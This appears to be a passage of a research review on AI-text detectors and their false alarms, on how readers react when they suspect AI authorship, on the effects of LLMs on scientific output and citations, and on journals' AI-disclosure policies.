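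Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from four language models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. GPTZero and Originality.ai did less well, and Jabarian and Imas judged neither suitable for texts under 50 words, which rules out a good many personal messages. The fourth, a free detector trained on output from the outdated GPT-2, was useless for any serious purpose. According to a Becker Friedman Institute brief, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), it wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human text. The reliability of an accusation therefore depends heavily on which detector the accuser used.

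Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the detector versions of June 2026 and newer models. On 495 passages that 99 well-known authors wrote before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms and Originality.ai raised 19, or 3.8 percent, mostly on fiction. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human passages would still flag none of 495 about one time in twenty. All three detectors caught nearly all the text that models wrote from a plain request. But when Epoch AI showed the model five passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent, and 24 to 29 percent in scientific writing.

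All of these machine texts were written entirely by machine. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test for a scientist who drafts a paragraph and has a chatbot improve it, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rework each in several ways. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 2013–2015 originals. After Gemini improved the prose of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article itself, Pangram flagged 97 percent and GPTZero 84 percent.

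Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. That depends on what counts as acceptable, because their prompt asked Gemini for better, more human-sounding prose, not just corrected grammar, and a publisher might well call the result a rewrite. Their other point is harder to dispute. An abstract that an author thought through and Gemini polished can get the same result as one that Gemini composed, so the result doesn't show who did the thinking. Detection can also be easy to evade. After Karr and colleagues ran the reworked abstracts through a commercial tool for disguising machine text, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent, although Pangram had held up against a different tool in Jabarian and Imas's test.

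The results for the recent originals are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15 percent of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9 percent. Pangram's share ranged from 2 percent in chemistry to 27 percent in theology. Karr and colleagues suspect that long words and academic vocabulary trigger the detectors. But the older theology abstracts presumably had long words too, and no detector flagged any of them, which suggests that most of the recent flags reflect real use of LLMs. On the other hand, Gray's counts of marker words grew least in philosophy, history and law, which is evidence against this. Nobody knows how these abstracts were written, so it's unclear how many of the flags are correct.

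### Writers whose first language is not English

The claim that detectors are unfair to non-native writers goes back to Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors of the time on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors classified the eighth-graders' essays almost perfectly. But they wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, according to Liang's later account in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

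Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, may explain these false alarms. People with a limited English vocabulary use common words in common combinations, which are easy for a language model to predict. Liang and Yuksekgonul's group tested this by having ChatGPT change the vocabulary. False alarms fell sharply when it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and rose when it simplified the words in the American children's essays.

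The newer evidence is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on thousands of applications from 2020 to 2022, when hardly any applicant can have used a chatbot, so almost any flag was a false alarm. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3 percent. The rates were no higher among international applicants or those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. The study covered only two detectors and one competitive master's programme, whose applicants probably write better English than the TOEFL candidates in the earlier study, so the result may not hold for other detectors or writers. Still, the 61 percent figure that people continue to quote applies to the detectors of early 2023.

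The low false-alarm rates also cover only texts labelled "AI". Both detectors can instead label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part machine. If an institution treats "mixed" as an offence too, Pangram's false alarms rise to between 6 and 12 percent of applicants, depending on the year.

### What a flag proves about one person

A low false-alarm rate sounds like strong evidence against anyone the detector flags. How strong it is depends on how many of the texts were machine-written to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university checks 1,000 essays, that 100 of them are machine-written, and that the detector catches 90 percent of those. It flags 90 machine-written essays. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so 90 of the 99 flagged essays, about 91 percent, really are machine-written. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent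 it flags 45 human-written essays, and only 90 of 135, about 67 percent, are machine-written. In general, if *b* is the share of texts that are machine-written, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

(b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

In this example, a flagged student has a one in three chance of being innocent, even though the detector's false-alarm rate is 5 percent. That chance is higher where machine use is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, even the detector with the 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 10 innocent students for every 18 guilty ones.

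Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. A student who hands in 40 pieces of work over a degree, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, has about a one in three chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the mistakes fall at random. If they follow a person's style, as they did in 2023, most students will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged several times, and each flag may seem to confirm the last. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that the detector company Turnitin has given a 4 percent false-alarm rate for single sentences. At that rate, an honest essay of 25 sentences would contain one flagged sentence on average.

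An accuser therefore needs evidence besides the score. Karr and colleagues recommend drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation of the work, and would allow sanctions only when a person has judged that the effort was missing. A university can ask for this evidence, which the recipient of a condolence letter can hardly do.

### Messages that nobody suspects

Outside universities, most recipients don't seem to consider whether a message is machine-written. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, it was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's comments on a project. ChatGPT had written all four emails. Zhu and Molnar told some participants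 that Alex had written the email word by word, others that a chatbot had generated all of it, and others that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing, and did not mention AI when recruiting anyone. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale where zero is the average. Alex scored 0.39 when participants knew Alex had written the text and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used a chatbot, a gap of 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. One participant wrote of being "very upset and hurt" that Alex had not taken the time. When participants had no information about who wrote the text, Alex scored 0.43, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.39.

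Participants who knew that a chatbot was possible gave Alex 0.13. If they were averaging their opinions of the two possible Alexes, weighted by how likely they thought each was, the implied probability of machine authorship is

(0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39),

or about 19 percent. Some of them may simply have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, in which case their real suspicion was higher than this. Still, 46 percent of the same participants said they had used a chatbot within the past two weeks to write or edit a message to somebody. They guessed that only 34 percent of the people close to them had ever done so.

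A second experiment, seven months later, had 654 participants and different material, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. The pattern was the same, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*. Participants who knew nothing about the source assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human author. Heavy chatbot users were no more suspicious than anyone else, although Molnar wrote in The Conversation that they judged senders known to have used AI slightly less harshly.

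This seems to conflict with the five readers who caught nearly everything, but Russell and colleagues had asked those five to look for machine text. People who can recognise machine prose won't necessarily check a friend's thank-you note for it. The experiments were limited to imagined situations, wholly machine-written messages and American participants. The first dates from late 2024, and people may have become warier since. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which readers, unprompted, accuse a book of being machine-written, though it is an open question whether they are right.

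### When the suspicion is false

Readers who suspect that a writer used AI tend to judge that writer more harshly, even when they are wrong. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed participants profiles of invented freelance writers, each with a sample press release, and mentioned that the freelancers might have used AI. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers had edited half of them to use rarer words and wordier sentences, changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers", for example. Participants who were sure that a person had written the sample rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 75 out of 100, compared with around 40 for those who were sure it was AI. Some may have disliked the writing first and blamed AI afterwards, so suspicion may not explain the whole difference.

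The three experiments, with 940 usable participants in total, also compared which freelancers came under suspicion. Participants thought the sample was AI-generated in 42 percent of cases when the profile showed a man and 35 percent when it showed a woman, a gap that appeared only in the wordier press releases. Black and white freelancers fared about equally. Freelancers with East Asian names and faces drew suspicion in 42 percent of cases, against 35 percent for white Americans, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for the style of the text. Freelancers in all groups lost about the same amount in quality ratings and in the chance of work once they were suspected. The experiments provide modest evidence of bias and much stronger evidence that a florid style is risky for anyone.

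Admissions officers behaved similarly with real essays. The more an officer suspected AI, the lower the rating, even after Isley and colleagues controlled for the essay's quality and GPTZero's classification of its authorship. That classification made no detectable difference to the rating. An applicant who used no AI could therefore lose as much as one whose essay was entirely machine-written, if the officer suspected both equally. The programme forbade AI but had no procedure for detecting or judging breaches, so an applicant marked down on suspicion would not have been told or had a chance to respond.

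Students at least usually find out that they have been accused. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among university teachers can "slide into full-on paranoia", and pointed to a growing number of lawsuits by students whose colleges had failed or expelled them on suspicion of using AI. Hindi (2026) notes in *Does a typo prove you're human?* that "Did AI write that?" has become an insult online. Readers used to hold typing errors against a writer, particularly on dating sites. But Russell and colleagues' expert readers took small errors as a sign of a human author and flawless grammar as a reason for doubt, so a writer who wants to avoid suspicion now has some reason to leave a mistake in.

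## Has machine assistance made scientific papers better or worse?

An LLM can improve the wording of a paper without improving the research in it. Researchers have therefore looked separately at how many papers scientists write, which ones pass peer review, whether the works they cite exist, and what specialists think of the prose. The results are mixed. Most come from observing what scientists chose to do, so it is hard to tell how much of any change LLMs caused.

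### More papers per scientist

The main evidence on output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

Kusumegi and colleagues first had to work out who used an LLM, and from when. They estimated the share of machine-written text in single abstracts with the kind of mixture model that Liang and colleagues had used on whole collections. They used abstracts from 2022 as the human sample and rewrites by GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, as the machine sample. The estimated shares in later abstracts formed two groups, one near zero and one well above it, and they set the threshold at 10 percent.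 They treated an author's first abstract above the threshold as the moment of adoption and assumed that the author kept using LLMs from then on.

They then compared adopters with similar authors who had no such abstract by June 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopters went from 2 papers a year to 3, while non-adopters went from 2 to 2.2. Adopters' output grew by a factor of 1.5 and non-adopters' by 1.1, so adopters wrote about 36 percent more than one would otherwise expect (1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36). The real analysis made this comparison month by month for people who had posted at least four papers from 2018 to 2021, and allowed for each author's usual output. It left out the month of adoption, because an adopter has by definition posted something in that month. It also excluded research on AI, which was growing fast for other reasons.

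Output among adopters of machine assistance rose by 36.2 percent relative to non-adopters on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. In a second calculation, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated the increase at 0.55 to 0.83 papers a year, for authors who had averaged about two.

The increase also varied with the author's background, which the researchers guessed from names and institutions. It ranged from 23.7 percent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 percent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. On bioRxiv, the increase for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries was 40 percent.

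Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show that LLMs caused the increase. Scientists chose whether to use an LLM, and someone with a new grant and new doctoral students may both write more papers and want more help with them. The comparison group could also include people who had stopped posting preprints, since the detector can flag only authors who post and has more chances to flag those who post often. Either effect would inflate the estimate. Detection errors probably lower it, because authors who thoroughly reworked an LLM's prose would have been counted as non-adopters. The method treated a whole team as adopters when one member used an LLM, but the results were much the same when the researchers counted only first and last authors, who usually do most of the writing.

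The increase appeared in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors in the data, so a few unusual fields cannot account for it. LLMs probably caused some of it, but the study cannot show how much. The data end in mid-2024, before models could do much more than help with text and code.

### Complex writing as a sign of quality

Referees have long taken fluent, sophisticated prose as a rough signal that the authors know their subject. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still works. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, an old readability score, turned upside down so that harder texts score higher:

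complexity = 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) − 206.835.

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −12. Lengthening the sentences to 30 words raises the score to about −7, while lengthening the words to 2.2 syllables instead raises it to about 5. The score depends heavily on word length, so replacing "use" with "utilize" throughout makes a paper more sophisticated by this measure.

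The researchers used two proxies for quality. The first was whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The second was the scores referees gave to 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its referee reports even for rejected papers.

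Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, as earlier research had found, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal in ICLR scores, and when they counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity. The reversal was much weaker for sentence length alone, so it comes mainly from vocabulary.

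The ease of producing fluent prose explains only part of this. If everybody can write polished prose effortlessly, referees should no longer be able to learn anything from it, and the relationship should become flat. Something else must be making it negative. Perhaps authors with the weakest results rely on the program most, so very elaborate prose is now a sign that a paper has little else to offer. Kusumegi and colleagues similarly think that complex LLM prose often disguises weak science. But referees may also recognise the style and mark it down, as the admissions officers in Isley's study did with essays they suspected were machine-written. Publication and referees' scores both depend on people who have read the prose, so neither measure can separate these explanations.

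The reversal also compares LLM-assisted papers only with each other, so it does not show that they are worse on average than papers written without help. There is some evidence that they are not. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 69,209 health-informatics papers with a classifier trained on abstracts and LLM rewrites of them. The LLM-assisted papers were not consistently cited more or less than the others over equal periods after publication, and they had appeared in journals with a somewhat higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. However, the comparison covers only published papers, so it leaves out weak manuscripts that journals rejected.

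### References to works that do not exist

A hallucinated citation is a language model's reference to a work that does not exist. References have a regular form (surnames, a year, a title made of the field's usual terms, a journal), so a program that predicts likely words can easily produce a convincing fake. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two raters checked 300 references that three recent chatbots had supplied on topics in neurological intensive care and found that 85 (28 percent) matched no existing publication.

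To find out how many such references reach the literature, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, the biomedical archive that Holzwarth and colleagues used. Four of the team had also worked on the *Science* study. A program searched for each reference's title in two large bibliographic databases and found 95 percent of them. An LLM then removed references to news articles and other non-academic material and repaired titles that the software had garbled, which left 1.5 percent without a match. The last step was to search for these in Google Scholar.

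A genuine reference can fail all these tests, for example if it cites an obscure journal in another language. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references instead of judging each one. As with the counts of marker words, they used the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. The share of references unmatched then shows how often the procedure fails on genuine ones, and any later excess is probably due to LLMs. If 0.3 percent of references were unmatched in 2022 and 0.7 percent in 2025, for instance, the estimated share invented by LLMs would be 0.4 percent.

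The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and climbed steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. The projected total for 2025 was 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections. This total is imprecise because the data stopped in August and the researchers extended a fitted curve through December. But they had reason to call it conservative, because a real title with invented authors counted as a match. According to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged invented agreed with the statistical estimate.

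Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were spread thinly across many papers. They had expected that a few careless or dishonest authors might account for most of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. The pattern was similar in biology and medicine but weaker on SSRN, where the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points. The most likely explanation is that authors ask a chatbot for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and check only some of them.

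Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a separate audit of PubMed Central that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the affected papers, 91 percent had only one or two, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented.

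The two audits show the same trend but very different numbers of invented references. Topaz's team found 4,046 over more than three years (Badalova and Mayr, 2026, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*), whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Most of the difference is probably due to method, because Topaz's team checked only references with a digital identifier, and invented references often lack a working one. Their figure is best read as a count of the clearest cases, and Zhao's as an estimate of the total.

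In some smaller samples, fabricated references are less evenly spread. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in 50 survey papers about AI. All 13 were in four papers, and 11 were in just two. Those two papers also had many other faulty references, which suggests general carelessness. Fifty papers of one type cannot overturn an audit of 2.5 million, but they suggest that some papers are careless throughout while others contain a single slip. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that verified cases at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications.

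Papers with invented references tended to have less experienced senior authors. Before 2023 these researchers had published 62 percent fewer papers than comparable authors on arXiv, and 27 percent fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 79 percent of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators, and that 85 percent of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published journal versions.

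Software can help people check references, but it cannot replace human checking. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which they had already found to be faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so an editor who rejected papers on its flags alone would turn away many honest authors.

References to real works that do not support the claim may be a more serious problem than invented references. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references were only the "tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but nobody has a reliable way to count misused references, and scientists misquoted each other long before LLMs.

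There is also evidence that LLMs help researchers find relevant work outside the standard list. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting LLMs, authors were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less famous. But Zhao and colleagues found that invented references credited to real scientists favoured those who were already prominent, as did the genuine references in the same papers. The first finding covers all adopters up to mid-2024, while the second covers only papers with unmatched references. Researchers who use an LLM to search and then read what it finds may cite more widely, while those who paste in its suggestions get the names most common in its training data.

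### What specialists think of the rewritten prose

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, presented at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, Miletić and Falk (2026) tested how researchers judge machine-edited prose. They took paragraphs, mostly from the introductions of 2022 papers on language technology, and asked GPT-3.5 to improve them, using prompts that their colleagues and students really used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the same field each compared 20 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and said which paragraph in each pair better fitted statements about clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement.

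On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 2 (a strong preference in every case), the 20 participants favoured the LLM's version by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and a tiny 0.12 for authenticity. There was no reliable difference for trustworthiness, and they preferred the original version of many paragraphs. Miletić and Falk then interviewed five of the participants, who were generally negative about LLM writing even though the ratings overall had favoured it. Most of the five had guessed which text in a pair was the LLM's, but without much confidence.

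Five interviews are too few to show what specialists think of LLM use, and the five may have preferred the originals. The ratings are better evidence, but Miletić and Falk chose the pairs by hand and removed those with obvious LLM errors, so real rewriting will often be worse. The raters judged style, and nobody asked them whether the new paragraph still made the same claim. GPT-3.5 also often deleted references when it improved a text, which a reader comparing two paragraphs for clarity could easily overlook.

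The improved paragraphs used longer words and a smaller range of them, so it is a little surprising that raters preferred them for clarity. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that preprint abstracts also moved towards longer words after 2022, and scored lower on readability formulas. But their sentences became less deeply nested, which may well make them easier for specialists who know the long words. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) warns that denser terminology could make papers harder for people outside the field. Miletić and Falk's raters were all insiders, so their ratings cannot show whether outsiders find the papers harder.

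### Are papers becoming more alike?

Experiments outside science suggest that LLMs make texts more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one in which essays written with a model were less varied than essays written alone. In another, people who received a model's ideas wrote better short stories, but the stories were more alike. A model's help could therefore benefit each writer while leaving readers of the whole collection with less variety.

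For scientific papers, the best measurement comes from Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*. They compared papers in eight fields with work from the preceding five years, always using 3,000 earlier papers so that growth in the literature could not create more matches. A program converted each 160-word passage into a list of numbers, giving passages with similar meanings similar lists. Two passages matched if their lists were very close and they shared at least six distinctive terms. To exclude plain copying, matching passages could not share a run of five words.

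From 2015 to 2020, about 0.43 percent of a paper's text matched recent work under a strict test. By 2025 the share had risen to 1.34 percent, which is still small, and a quarter of papers had at least one matching passage. The rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Doron-Arad and Mossel think LLMs may have sped up a convergence already under way, but they say their study does not establish the cause.

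Feng and colleagues provide a closer link to LLMs. Among health-informatics papers from the same years, those with signs of LLM help each covered fewer topics and used wording more typical of those topics. This could mean that authors now explain more clearly where their work belongs, or that they describe different work in the same terms. A new result can appear in conventional prose, so neither study shows that the ideas have become less original.

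### Second-language authors and referees

People who work in a second language seem to gain the most. Output increased most for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found the fastest growth in use among early-career and other less established researchers in countries where English is not the main language. In the health-informatics papers, first authors from outside the English-speaking countries were also more common when an LLM had assisted the writing. That could reflect only who uses the tools, and it does not prove that LLMs brought anyone into science who would otherwise have stayed out.

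*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) compared the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country, with those of American papers from the same field and year. After ChatGPT's release, similarity to the American papers increased more for articles with LLM marker words than for those without. The increase was largest in lower-impact journals and among all-domestic teams in countries whose languages differ most from English. Referees who would once have been put off by clumsy English may now read as far as the results. But the change also makes papers more uniform, with American usage as the model. The measure cannot completely separate wording from subject matter.

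LLMs may save these authors time, but the large studies did not measure how long anyone worked, so the saving is inferred from the number of papers. The inference is plausible because drafting in a foreign language is slow. However, the invented references suggest that some authors save time by not checking the program's output.

More papers also mean more work for referees. ICLR's 7,243 submissions in 2024 produced about 28,000 referee reports, or nearly four each. If half the authors in a field wrote 36 percent more papers and everything else stayed the same, the field would need 18 percent more reports from the same people. This is only an illustration, because researchers have measured the growth in preprints but not the hours referees spend. Feng and colleagues list the burden on referees as a question for future research. Some venues already limit how many papers an author may submit.

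Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors, with more papers to sort and no longer able to judge them by the writing, will look at the authors' reputations and universities instead. That would hurt the scientists the tools have helped most, many of whom work at less famous institutions. This is still a conjecture, and their data don't cover how editors choose papers.

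## What do journals, preprint servers and conferences demand, and do writers comply?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, several research articles listed it as an author. Many journals have since banned this. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advise journals, issued guidance that has become the common rule. Under this guidance, a program cannot be an author, and the people who sign a paper are responsible for everything in it and must declare any use of AI.

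In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) classified the AI guidelines of 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 accepted AI if authors declared it, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more journals required a declaration, bringing the share that did to roughly 85 percent. Nearly all the journals that accept AI allow it for writing and editing. *Science*, for instance, lets authors use it for writing if they declare it. Most journals ask for the declaration in the paper itself, usually in the methods section, just before the references or in the acknowledgements, and a few ask for it only in the cover letter or the submission form.

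Programs can't be listed as authors because they don't meet the ICMJE's definition, which has four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the text or reviewed it critically "for important intellectual content", approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. A program can draft text and analyse data, but it can't be held to account for a mistake as a person can when an editor asks them to explain a figure, correct it or retract the paper. Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, likewise writes in an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* that authors must be able to take "both moral and legal responsibility" for what they submit.

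Most journals have preferred asking authors to declare AI use over banning it, partly for practical reasons. Hosseini and colleagues argued in 2023 that bans would be hard to enforce and would lead authors to hide their use of AI.

### Is directing a program a kind of authorship?

A person can take responsibility for a paper and meet the ICMJE's conditions for authorship without writing any of it, according to *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares two professors. Smith gives a postdoc a thesis, a rough structure and some citations, and asks for a draft. Smith criticises the draft, the postdoc revises it, and Smith checks the argument and references and signs as senior author. Jones does the same with an LLM, declares its use, and signs alone.

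Smith counts as an author in most sciences. Supplying the thesis contributes to the design, and reviewing the draft critically is an accepted alternative to writing it. Jones contributed the same things, so Jones must be an author too. Anyone who disagrees has to deny that Smith is an author or find a relevant difference between the two.

Denying that Smith is an author would be awkward because scientific authorship has long included people who write nothing. A 2021 paper on Covid vaccination in *Anaesthesia* had more than 15,000 co-authors. Hurshman and colleagues accept that other fields may need a stricter idea of authorship, since a poet's work is mostly putting things into words, and readers of law articles expect every author to have written some of the text.

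Looking for a difference between Smith and Jones is more promising. Smith trains a junior colleague and Jones trains nobody, but Hurshman and colleagues reply that this is a reason to discourage what Jones does, not to deny that Jones is an author. Responsibility matters more, because a postdoc can be trusted not to invent a reference and blamed for doing so, while an LLM can be neither trusted nor blamed. They conclude that Jones has to check the text more closely than Smith does, and that a user who doesn't check it fails the condition of critical review and is not an author. The people who left invented references in their arXiv preprints seem to have failed that condition, at least for their bibliographies.

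One reply comes from Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), which argues that a text deserves more attention if a respected colleague laboured to choose its words than if it "reflects only their passive after-the-fact assent". Jones, who supplied the thesis and criticised the draft, was not passive. But a reader who has only the finished paper cannot distinguish Jones from someone who typed one line and approved whatever came back. Smith's paper at least involved a second person who chose the words and could be asked about them. So the senior-author argument seems right about Jones, but an editor has to trust that a given author worked as Jones did.

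Proponents of the comparison also find it unfair that Jones is listed as sole author while Smith, for the same work, is listed after the postdoc. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to list the program as an author, which nearly all journals forbid, but they do not commit to a particular policy.

### Ideas that arrive without their source

Two of the same philosophers, Brian Earp and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, have described a problem that neither checking nor declaring fully solves. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher who asks ChatGPT to turn a half-formed argument into a paragraph. The result seems to be just what the researcher was trying to say, but it closely follows a forgotten 1975 paper that was in the model's training data and that the researcher has never read. The paper goes uncited, although nobody copied it on purpose.

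Responsibility depends on how the old paper's idea got into the text. If the researcher had pasted the paper into the chat and then failed to cite it, that would be ordinary negligence. If the program had found it through a web search, the source could be traced, at least in principle. The hard case is an idea that comes from the model's training, because neither the user nor the program may be able to trace it.

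Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in plagiarism. The plagiarist gets undeserved credit, and the original author loses credit that is due. Declaring the use of ChatGPT addresses the first wrong, since readers learn that the researcher did not work out the paragraph alone, but it does not credit the author whose 1975 argument the paragraph reproduces. Publishing every prompt would not credit her either, and it would give referees too much to read and make researchers more guarded in how they work. Leaving out the source also harms readers. If someone found an error in the argument three years later and someone else then repaired it, a paper that doesn't cite the original does not lead readers to either.

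Something similar has always happened between people, as when a colleague suggests an idea from a paper they read decades ago and have forgotten. Earp and colleagues think the machine version differs in scale, and in that a colleague can share the blame while a program cannot. They also concede that the causal link is doubtful for any one obscure paper, because a model that has learned a great deal about a subject might produce the same idea if the paper had never existed. In that case, it is unclear that the paper's author was wronged. The link is stronger for a paper that is well known within a small field.

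The case is hypothetical, and real ones would be hard to count because evidence of where the idea came from is missing. The most useful remedy they mention, and the most traditional, is to treat a machine's paragraph as a draft and search the literature for anyone who has made the same point before. Journals already expect a literature search, but authors who believe an idea is their own have less reason to do one.

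### Seventy-six declarations

The common rule depends on authors declaring their use of AI, and very few do. The 76 declarations already mentioned come from He and Bu, who searched the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. The declaration rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Authors who declared AI help mostly named ChatGPT and mostly described general help with writing, editing or readability.

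To test whether journals' AI policies affect how much authors use LLMs, He and Bu estimated the machine-written share of the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a statistical method from the same family as Liang's mixture model, and checked the trend with marker words, a detector and a set of full texts. The share rose steeply from 2023, and equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. This held across disciplines, for open-access and subscription journals, and for English-speaking and other countries.

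Only 27 of the 5,114 journals tried to stop authors from using AI, which He and Bu say is neither practical nor necessary. The rest of those with a policy asked for a declaration, so machine-written text in them does not show that the policies failed. The number of declarations is a better test. About two-thirds of the 76 declarations came from journals with a policy, but roughly 70 percent of all the journals in the study had one, so a policy does not seem to have made a declaration much more likely.

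He and Bu list several limits. They collected the policies in 2025 without knowing when each journal had adopted its own, so some papers they counted under "journals with a policy" must have appeared before the policy did. Peer review takes months, so a recent rule would have had little effect on published papers yet. Their full-text sample leaned towards open-access publishers. Their estimates also could not distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, so they could not tell how many of the authors who disclosed nothing had broken a rule. An author who used an LLM to tidy the grammar may reasonably have thought there was nothing to declare.

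The figure of 76 may also be somewhat too low because He and Bu counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals put them in a separate statement before the references or collect them on the submission form. Even if He and Bu missed nine declarations out of ten, the true rate would be about one percent.

For early 2025 they report about 40 papers with signs of AI for every one that admits it. However, the 40 seems to be based on amounts of text rather than numbers of papers. If many papers each contain a little machine-written text, as the biomedical evidence suggests, far more than 40 papers have had some help for each one that declares it.

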